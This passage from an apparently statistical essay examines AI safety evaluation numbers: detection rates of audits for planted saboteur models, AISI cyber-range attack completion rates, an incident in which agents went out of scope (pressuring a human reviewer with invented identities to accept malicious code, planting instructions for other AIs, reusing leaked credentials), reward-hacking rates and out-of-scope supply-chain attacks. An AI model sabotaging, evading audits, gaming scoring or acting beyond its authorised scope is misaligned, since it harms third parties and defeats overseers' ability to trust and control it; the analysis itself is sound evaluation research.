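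With uniform priors, three detections out of three give a Beta(4, 1) posterior for the detection rate, with a mean of 0.8. No false alarms in two give a Beta(1, 3) posterior for the false-alarm rate, with a mean of 0.25. A saboteur therefore passes with probability 0.2 and a harmless model with probability 0.75. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.75, or about 0.27, so a pass cuts the odds that a model is a saboteur by a factor of 3.75. If the probability of sabotage was 10% before the audit, it is 2.9% after a pass. If the next model resembles the controls, using the means is exact, because the probability that a new saboteur passes, averaged over the posterior, is one minus the mean detection rate.

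A more cautious calculation uses a detection rate of 0.29, the bottom of its exact interval, and assumes no false alarms. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 0.71, so a pass cuts the odds of sabotage by a factor of only 1.4 and lowers the probability from 10% to 7.3%. Assuming no false alarms still favors the audit, because false alarms make harmless models pass less often and so make a pass less informative. If the false-alarm rate were 0.25, 71% of saboteurs and 75% of harmless models would pass, and the audit would be nearly worthless.

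The choice of prior also has a large effect, because five verdicts contribute little information. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, gives means of 0.875 and 0.17 from the same verdicts, which raises the factor from 3.75 to 6.7.

With uniform priors, the automated agent alone has an estimated detection rate of 0.4 and the same false-alarm rate of 0.25. A pass from the agent then divides the odds that a model is sabotaging by 1.25.

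A simple formula shows which further tests would help most. If an auditor catches all of *n* saboteurs and clears all of *m* harmless models, uniform priors give a factor of

$$(n+2)\times\frac{m+1}{m+2}.$$

With three saboteurs, a pass can cut the odds of sabotage by a factor of at most 5, however many harmless models are included. With two harmless models, the auditor would have to catch 12 out of 12 saboteurs for the factor to exceed 10. A factor of 100 would require catching about 100 saboteurs without missing one. Building that many models that differ in relevant ways would be a much larger project than this one.

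A flag multiplies the odds that a model is a saboteur by *q*₁/*q*₀, which is 3.2 for the posterior means. If 1% of models were saboteurs, a flag would raise the probability to only 3%, and most flagged models would be harmless. But an auditor who flags a model can usually produce the transcripts, and a transcript of a model disabling a safety monitor is much stronger evidence than this ratio suggests. An auditor who passes a model has no comparable evidence, so the value of a pass depends almost entirely on the audit's detection and false-alarm rates.

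Those rates do not apply to other kinds of fault. The main sandbagging game of Taylor and colleagues had one detection among two sandbagging models and false alarms on all three others. The same method gives a detection rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.8, so a pass would multiply the odds that a model is sandbagging by 2.5. Nobody should believe that figure, because it comes from only five models. The 3.75 also comes from five models, and it deserves more trust only because the transcripts show how the auditor succeeded.

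### "Can catch" and "would detect"

Treutlein and colleagues say in their title that auditing "can catch" an overt saboteur, and one success is enough to establish that. They also draw a stronger conclusion, that the result suggests Anthropic's audit "would detect" overt sabotage by current Claude models. Most readers would take "would detect" to mean a detection rate close to 100%, in models that nobody built for a test. But an audit with a detection rate of 80% catches three saboteurs out of three about half the time (51%), and an audit with a rate of 50% does so one time in eight. The conclusion therefore needs the word "suggests", which people can easily drop when they repeat it.

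The auditor's task was easier in this experiment than in a real audit. Treutlein and colleagues say the main limitation is that their saboteurs did not hide their goal. All of the saboteurs also sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. A model that merely performed a little worse than it could on safety research would leave no such evidence. To catch it, an auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents do effectively. The saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. The auditor obtained some of the incriminating statements by supplying the opening words of a model's answer or reading its private reasoning, and these techniques may work only on models trained in this artificial way. A model that recognised the audit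 as a test could also behave well until its release.

The harmless models made the task harder because both misbehaved more often than the Claude models that Anthropic sells, in erratic ways unrelated to sabotage. In one transcript, a harmless model acting as a monitor gave a clearly false report. Compared with the production version of Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their average scores, and the agent would have succeeded without Bowman. The agent still might not catch a real saboteur on its own, because the test saboteurs had the same erratic habits as the harmless models, and those habits raised their scores. Treutlein and colleagues leave to future work the case of a saboteur that otherwise behaves as well as a production model.

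Bowman also had only two hours for five models, an average of 24 minutes each. Anthropic's real audits take longer and use more methods. A full audit may well detect overt saboteurs at a higher rate, but this experiment did not measure that.

The restriction to overt sabotage matters most when someone uses a pass as evidence that a model is safe in general. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being a saboteur, split equally between overt saboteurs and concealed ones that pass the audit as often as harmless models do. With the posterior means from above, a pass lowers the total chance of sabotage from 10% to 6.6%, compared with 2.9% if every saboteur were overt. Concealed saboteurs account for nearly four-fifths of the remaining risk, and this experiment had no positive control for them.

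### The result as evidence for a later model

Anthropic used the experiment in this way within weeks. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, argues that this newer model is very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's auditors. One reason it gives is that Anthropic's methods catch "at least the large majority" of the concerning behaviours studied, at least in weaker models. The report cites the three saboteurs and two harmless models as evidence, and states that the saboteurs were not explicitly trained in concealment.

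Anthropic cites three other exercises. The first is the game with four teams. The second is the automated audit that found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. One of the three it missed, a quiet form of underperformance on research, is directly relevant to sabotage. In the third, the automated audit rated four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than matched baseline models, and a short manual review found seriously deceptive behaviour in all four.

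Together, the three exercises that tested more than one model or behaviour produced 14 detections in 17 cases, or 82%. The exact interval is 57% to 96%, so the detection rate for other behaviours could be only slightly above one half. The interval assumes that the 17 cases are independent and comparable, although some involved a human auditor and others did not.

False alarms are harder to count. The manual review of the Sonnet 4 versions found concerning behaviour in all four baselines too, though to a lesser degree, and Anthropic attributes this to how it trained them. The false-alarm rate was 4 of 4 if any concerning behaviour counts as a flag, but the baselines could not have been flagged at all if a flag means "worse than the matched baseline". A new production model has no matched baseline that auditors know to be sound, so neither rule gives a false-alarm rate for a real audit.

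Anthropic expects its current methods to be substantially better than those in the exercises, but acknowledges that it had not fully repeated the tests with its newest tools or on versions of its most capable models. Those models are also the most likely to evade detection. A detection rate from Sonnet 4.5 therefore applies to Opus 4.6 only if auditing has improved as much as the models have.

The outside evaluation group METR examined this argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity, or detection rate, of the alignment assessment. METR found some mild misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that the assessment had missed. Each miss works like an unplanned positive control, since it is a real fault in the audited model that the audit failed to find. METR marked itself "uncertain" on the claim that the model could not hide harmful goals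 from the assessment. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

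## Simulated network attacks completed in 3 and then 6 of 10 attempts

Tests of what a model can do are easier to repeat than audits for hidden goals, because testers can restart a task from the same state as often as they like. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs such tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

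### Results from April to July 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

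In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts. Four closed models had finished it by then, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *It was in the system card*, by the blogger onyxdigital, quotes a higher count from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, in which an early checkpoint finished in 8 of 10.

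| Model | Results published | Attempts finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Opus 5, early checkpoint | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |

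Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders, and setting off an alert carried no penalty. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in AISI's cyber tests the model learns whether it has completed the task but gets no signals about partial progress. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, and AISI expects a larger budget to help it further. Its 30% success rate therefore applies to attempts with this token budget.

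### "Can finish" and "finishes 30% of the time"

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can finish the range. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts show this, and so does Kimi K3's single success. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated its published capability results, and *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no known case of successful cheating in them. The evidence for Kimi K3 is more fragile because it depends on one transcript. If a reviewer later found a forbidden shortcut in that transcript, Kimi K3 would have no successes left, whereas the newer Mythos checkpoint would still have five after losing one.

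Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model finishes. The first Mythos checkpoint finished 30% of the time, but the interval of 7% to 65% is consistent with a model that rarely succeeds or one that usually does.

Ten attempts are better suited to finding out whether a model can finish at all. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). That chance falls to 65% at a success rate of 10% and to 40% at 5%, so a ten-attempt test will often miss a weaker ability. If Kimi K3's true rate is 10%, the test had a 35% chance of recording no successes. Luck may also have affected which model was the first to finish. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts in April, but its true rate could be as high as 31%.

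An attacker who can retry cares about the chance of succeeding at least once. With a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance. But on a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder, which the range doesn't simulate.

AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once someone had gained access to the network. UK AISI / CAISI said much the same of Kimi K3 after one success in ten. Both claims are about what a model can do, so it hardly matters that one rests on three successes and the other on one. But both generalise from one simulated network to a class of real ones.

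News reports emphasised different results. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* described the single success in its headline and gave the count of one in ten in the article. A heading in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* described the model as getting halfway through the attack, which matches its average of 17 out of 32 steps. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give very different impressions of the model.

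### Comparing 3 of 10 with 6 of 10

In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer checkpoint had outperformed both its predecessor and GPT-5.5. That is true of the attempts AISI made, but it does not settle whether the newer checkpoint has a higher underlying success rate.

Fisher's exact test, which also served for the four audit teams, addresses that question. The two Mythos checkpoints had nine successes in 20 attempts between them. If both had the same success rate, every way of distributing the nine successes over the 20 attempts would be equally likely. The probability that the first checkpoint gets exactly *k* of them is then

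$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}}.$$

The nine successes could be distributed among the 20 attempts in 167,960 ways, and 62,120 of those split six to three or more unevenly, in either direction, which gives a p-value of 0.37. With the first checkpoint at 3 of 10, the newer one would have needed 9 of 10 to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since 8 of 10 gives a p-value of 0.07.

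A p-value of 0.37 does not show that the two checkpoints are equally good. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a test with ten attempts each would reach the threshold only 12% of the time. This probability of detecting a real difference is the test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, the standard approximation for the number of attempts per model is

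$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

For rates of 30% and 60%, this gives about 42 attempts per model. Fisher's test is more conservative than the approximation and requires nearly 50. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 30% to 45%, requires about 163 attempts per model.

The results suggest that the newer checkpoint completes the attacks more often, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Its observed rate is 30 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 12 points lower to 60 points higher, computed by Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals. A Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher rate.

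Equal counts in so few attempts also don't show that two models have equal success rates. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint each completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but Newcombe's interval for the difference between their rates extends 36 percentage points in each direction. Testers would need about 190 attempts per model to estimate a difference to within ten points either way when both rates are near one half.

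AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, from a second range called "Cooling Tower" that simulates an industrial control system. The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never finished it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts there, a version of Fisher's test that combines the two ranges gives a p-value of 0.07. This is much stronger evidence than the 0.37 from "The Last Ones" alone, but falls short of the usual 0.05 threshold.

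Token prices need not prevent larger tests. A full attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At that price, 42 attempts with each of two models would cost about $7,100, not counting staff time or transcript review. AISI has since released optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

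### What partial progress adds

A count of finished attempts doesn't distinguish a run that stalls at step 31 from one that stalls at step 3, so AISI also publishes the average number of steps completed. In April, this was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Opus 4.6 therefore got halfway on average, though it never finished.

The average number of steps completed partly reflects the same successes. Mythos Preview's three finished attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 completed steps. Its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of the six-step gap between the models comes from the three finished attempts.

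Ten attempts at a 32-step attack do not amount to 320 separate trials, because the steps form a chain and a model that cannot get past one obstacle has little chance to show what it could do later. Steps also differ in difficulty, so a gain of six steps may mean that a model overcame a single hard obstacle. AISI adds that step counts alone do not show whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it could not sustain a long plan. On "Cooling Tower", the first Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so, as AISI pointed out, its failure did not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

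AISI's charts surround each average with a shaded band from the worst run to the best. Readers may mistake this band for a confidence interval, which generally narrows as testers add runs, whereas the band can widen but never narrow. To test whether the difference between the averages of 22 and 16 steps is more than chance, an analyst would need the step count of every run. A permutation test could then shuffle the 20 counts between the two models many times and record how often a gap of six or more steps appeared between the averages.

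Partial progress was most informative for Kimi K3, which UK AISI / CAISI judged to be "significantly below" the leading American models. Counting only finished attempts, 1 of 10 against 7 of 10 gives a p-value of 0.02, and 1 of 10 against 6 of 10 gives 0.06. Kimi K3 also completed fewer steps, averaging 17 against 28.5 for the strongest American models. That gap would be surprising if the models were equally capable, though its exact uncertainty again depends on the individual runs.

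### Ten attempts at one target

The same model can take a different route through the same network each time because its text generation is partly random. Ten attempts on one network measure how results vary between runs but not between networks, just as four teams auditing one model could not show how success varies between models.

Suppose a model's success rate averages 50% over many networks, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between networks. Ten attempts at one randomly chosen network estimate that average with a standard error of 29 points. A hundred attempts at that network reduce the error only to 25 points, but ten attempts at each of ten randomly chosen networks reduce it to 9.

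AISI had only two ranges in May, so it left them out of its estimate of how fast cyber capability was growing. It based that estimate on a larger collection of short tasks and calculated the uncertainty by resampling both tasks and runs. In July, when it compared open models with closed ones, AISI described the results from its ranges as weaker evidence because there were so few of them. The Decoder's headline, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, was true in May, but it referred to only two simulations.

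### When two success rates are comparable

Fisher's test addresses chance but assumes that both rates measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates don't meet this assumption, and they set two conditions for a sound comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that the observed rates measure those quantities accurately. To define the quantities, they ask researchers to specify what counts as success, which population of targets or requests the test represents, and the attacker's resources and constraints.

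They liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, a flaw that a larger trial would not fix. Their main example from AI is the study that allowed 392 tries per goal. It compared two ways to make a Llama 2 chatbot answer harmful requests and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the 89% figure, a request counted as a success if the most promising of 392 answers was harmful, while the 31% figure was based on a single answer to each request.

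Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by putting 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 specialised methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries. The two figures come from different judges, so they are not exactly comparable, but the specialised method may have added little to repetition.

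AISI's comparison of 3 of 10 with 6 of 10 is much better. Both sets of attempts had the same range, definition of success and token budget, and each attempt counted once. The comparison is coherent if AISI also kept the surrounding software and instructions the same. Comparing one model's best attempt with another's average would not be coherent. Some of AISI's charts show lines for both averages and best attempts, with the best attempts labelled.

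Resources are harder to match. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on many difficult tests depend heavily on the token budget, and that newer models usually gain more from a large one. They recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. This was only partly possible in April, when several older models had 10 or 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. The same number of tokens also costs different amounts on different models. A full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open models. To test what an attacker could do with $1,000, an evaluator would have to give the models very different numbers of attempts.

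In the comparison with Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the results compare what the models can do and do not show which publicly available model would be more useful to an attacker.

The range measures success more reliably than most jailbreak tests, because completed milestones leave less room for error than a judge's opinion of whether an answer is harmful. It is less clear that a model that finishes the range could attack a real company, since "The Last Ones" contains a deliberate path for the attacker and nobody tries to stop the attack. AISI said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

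## Nineteen unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs

AISI's cyber ranges measure what a model can do when told to attack a simulated network. In July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and found that AI agents in a routine evaluation on these ranges had acted against real people and organisations on the internet, which nobody had told them to do. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts both actions and runs, and the headline rate depends on which count is used.

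### What AISI counted

The evaluation compared an existing range with a new one. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and Sol took the other two in a single run. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

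In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a human reviewer into accepting it. The reviewer refused. As part of the same effort, the agent tried to contact people directly and to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Actions are harder to count than runs. According to OpenAI (2026), one of Sol's two actions consisted of reusing a credential that another agent had left in public, trying to get around account limits, and registering accounts with outside providers. A different reviewer could have counted three actions. It is simpler to judge whether a run contains any unsanctioned action, although reviewers still have to agree on where the scope of the test ended.

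### Four rates from one evaluation

| Count | Rate | Exact 95% interval, if runs were independent | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 actions in 122 runs | 0.16 per run | Not a proportion | Average number of actions per run, for this mix of models |
| 10 of 122 runs | 8% | 4% to 15% | Chance that a run contains at least one action, for this mix of models |
| 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs | 21% | 10% to 36% | The same chance for Mythos 5 |
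| 1 of 35 Sol runs | 3% | 0.1% to 15% | The same chance for Sol |

The first rate is the average number of actions per run. One run can contain several actions, so the average could exceed one, and the binomial formulas do not apply to it. A reader who sees "19 in 122" may think that 16% of runs went wrong, nearly twice the true share of 8%. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* avoided this confusion by giving the number of actions and the number of runs in the same sentence.

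The models took unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs, but that rate depends on how many runs each model got. Mythos 5 had 35% of the runs. If all seven models had received equal numbers of runs and misbehaved at the same rates, the overall rate would have been 3.4%. A company deciding whether to use Mythos 5 needs that model's own rate, 21%, because the 8% understates how often it misbehaved.

The five models with no recorded actions had about nine runs each. If a model took no actions in nine runs, the exact interval for its rate is 0% to 34%, so we cannot conclude from AISI's data that any of the five is better behaved than Mythos 5. Sol had more runs, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.02 for its difference from Mythos 5, which again assumes that the runs were independent.

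### Why 21% is not a rate for ordinary use

AISI designed the evaluation to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. It did not tell the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable to the agent within its intended scope.

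Each of these conditions may have raised the rate. Nobody varied them one at a time, so we can't tell from the counts how much each contributed. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because AISI found that agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI was unsure how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

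The 21% therefore estimates how often Mythos 5 would misbehave if AISI repeated the same evaluation under the same conditions. Ordinary users give a model different, usually easier tasks, with the filters on. No statistical correction can turn the 21% into a rate for ordinary use. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, and claims only that it was "possible, sustained, and new".

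Even as an estimate for a repeat of the evaluation, the 21% is less precise than its interval suggests, because what happened in one run changed the chance of misbehaviour in later ones. According to AISI, the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind. Sol's run was part of this too, since the credential it reused came from another company's agent. If AISI had isolated the runs from each other, fewer than ten might have included unsanctioned actions.

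### The design effect

Survey researchers have a standard way to work out how much information such connected results contain. They call a group of related results a cluster. If every cluster has *m* results, and *r* is the correlation between two results in the same cluster, the variance of the overall rate is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor called the design effect:

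$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\,r, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

If *r* is 0, the results are independent and the effective sample size is the full *n*. If *r* is 1, all results in a cluster are the same, and the effective sample size is the number of clusters.

In the invented example from the start, four teams each attacked a chatbot 50 times. It refused in 194 of 200 attempts (97%), and all six failures came from one team. If the 200 attempts are treated as independent, the exact interval for the refusal rate is 94% to 99%. Analysis of variance, which compares the spread between teams with the spread within them, gives a correlation of about 0.10 between attempts by the same team. The design effect is then 1 + 49 × 0.10 = 5.9, so the 200 attempts carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. An exact interval for 33 of 34, which is also 97%, runs from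 85% to almost 100%. Even this small correlation reduces the effective sample by about five-sixths, because each attempt is correlated with 49 others.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a formula that needs no separate estimate of *r*. It takes the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of results in the same cluster:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j}.$$

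Here *dᵢ* = *sᵢ* − *s̄*, where *sᵢ* is the score of result *i* and *s̄* is the overall average. When two results in a cluster are both above or both below the average, the product of their *d* values is positive, which increases the standard error. When the results in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

For the invented chatbot, the ordinary standard error is 1.2 percentage points and the clustered one is 2.6. The design effect implies a slightly larger value, 2.9, because the clustered formula works well with dozens or hundreds of clusters but tends to give standard errors that are too small when there are few. With four teams, neither method is dependable, because both use only those four to estimate how much teams differ.

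The correction is also large in real tests. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on several popular benchmarks. The 2,500 maths questions in MGSM are 250 problems translated into several languages. The ordinary standard error was 0.86 points and the clustered one was 1.62. The square of their ratio is about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions provided as much information as roughly 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

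The rate from AISI's incident is harder to correct for clustering, because all 122 runs belonged to one evaluation and agents in different runs could find each other's traces. If the 43 Mythos runs form a single cluster with a correlation of 0.1, which is a guess, they provide about as much information as eight independent runs. The correlation can't be estimated from these runs alone, because a single cluster contains no information about how much clusters differ. Data from other evaluations could provide an estimate, and AISI has begun to search its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

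### Twenty-five scenarios in Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, started publishing rates for a related kind of misbehaviour called reward hacking. An agent does this when it takes a shortcut that satisfies a task's scoring without doing the task properly. The rate in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and apparently for Claude Fable 5.2 as well. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

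Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system "in just 0.8% of scenarios". The 0.8% is actually a percentage of runs. There were only 25 scenarios, so even one would be 4%.

Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times but does not give the number of variants. The published rates narrow down the total number of runs. One variant per scenario would make 125 runs. The lowest rate, 0.8%, would then be 1 run, but 4.1% would be impossible, because 5 runs would be 4.0% and 6 would be 4.8%. Two, three, four or five variants per scenario cannot produce 4.1% either. If every scenario had the same number of variants and no runs were lost, the smallest design that fits is six variants, or 30 runs per scenario and 750 in total. The 0.8% would then be 6 runs and the 4.1% would be 31. With unequal numbers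 of variants, the total could be smaller.

The standard error of the 4.1% would be 0.7 points if the 750 runs were independent, but runs of the same scenario share its instructions, tools and any loophole. Suppose 30 of the 31 cheating runs came from one scenario in which the model always cheated. The standard error across scenarios would then be 4.0 points, and the 750 runs would give only as much information as 25 independent trials. The model would have a weakness in 1 of 25 scenarios, with an exact confidence interval of 0.1% to 20% for that share. If the cheating runs were spread across all the scenarios, a standard error of 0.7 points would be about right. The average alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a tracker that reports it should also report the rate for each scenario.

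More runs would not solve this. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from random variation in the answers. For *n* scenarios with *K* runs each, this is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right).$$

Extra runs reduce only the within part. In Miller's worked example, the success rates for different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes the between part 1/12 and the within part 1/6. With 25 scenarios run five times each, the standard error is 6.8 points. Running each scenario ten times lowers it to 6.3, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 5.8. Spreading the same 250 runs over 50 scenarios, five runs each, lowers it to 4.8. Gray Swan's precision may be more limited still, because its 25 scenarios share 11 environments.

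Cheating rates differ greatly between tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) put the rate for OpenAI's o3 at 0.7% of runs across a whole suite of tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists a test in which the rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer likely intended. With differences this large, an average over 25 scenarios depends heavily on which ones the company wrote.

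Each of the tracker's 25 scenarios contributes at most 4 points to a model's rate. One scenario could therefore account for the entire 3.3-point gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, and a different set of 25 might reverse the order. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% would take at least 16 scenarios, so one unlucky choice of scenario can't explain it, but it still applies only to the kinds of task that Gray Swan chose to write.

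### GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks

In September 2026, AISI published a fully simulated test that drew on earlier incidents. It checked whether models would attack software outside the permitted scope through its supply chain, meaning the outside code it depends on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

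AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra completed attacks on simulated internet targets only occasionally, so the 29.2% should not be quoted as the rate at which it disobeys an explicit restriction. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, since Astra may have noticed that the environment was artificial and behaved differently.

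OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order from AISI's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, whereas AISI's rate for Astra was 4.6 times its rate for Sol. Both results can be right, because OpenAI sampled its employees' coding work, where serious misbehaviour may be rare, while AISI built situations in which a model had already gone wrong or plausibly might. Neither ranking can be assumed to hold in the other setting. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, six days after release, to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

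### What a rounded percentage reveals about the count

Help Net Security reports Astra's rate as 29.2% without giving the number of runs, but many run counts could not produce that figure. The unrounded rate must lie between 29.15% and 29.25%. The smallest number of runs that can give a rate in that range is 24, since 7 of 24 is 29.17%. Up to 100 runs, the only others are 48, 65, 72, 89 and 96.

If both models had the same number of runs, Sol's 6.3% leaves only two possible totals below 100, which are 48 and 96. Sol would have 3 runs of 48 or 6 of 96, and the other model 14 of 48 or 28 of 96. Both totals put Sol at exactly 6.25%, so they fit only if that was rounded up to 6.3%. But AISI may have done several hundred runs, or a different number for each model. Any total of 1,000 or more fits, because possible rates are then at most 0.1 percentage points apart.

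Inferring the number of runs from percentages works better when one count is known. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs of AISI's cyber tests (14.1%), but gives only percentages for four other models: 11.4%, 12.6%, 9.1% and 7.8%. These match 54, 60, 43 and 37 runs out of 475. Slightly under half of all one-decimal percentages are possible with 475 runs, so four arbitrary ones would all fit about 5% of the time. It is reasonable to guess that every model had 475 runs, but a multiple of 475 would also fit.

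Such reconstructions can rule out an impossible claim. Astra's 29.2% couldn't have come from 499 runs, because 145 of 499 is 29.1% and 146 of 499 is 29.3%. But reconstruction can't replace the published count, because the denominators that remain possible often give very different confidence intervals. If the 29.2% came from 14 of 48 runs, the exact interval is 17% to 44%. If it came from 292 of 1,000, the interval is 26% to 32%. Both intervals would be wider if AISI repeated a few scenarios many times, and the percentage can't show whether it did.

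The number of GPT-5.5 runs can't be worked out from its rounded attack rate, since zero attacks is 0% of any number of runs. The true rate could be as high as 7% if there were 48 runs, but only 0.4% if there were 1,000.

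## Searches that found no universal jailbreak

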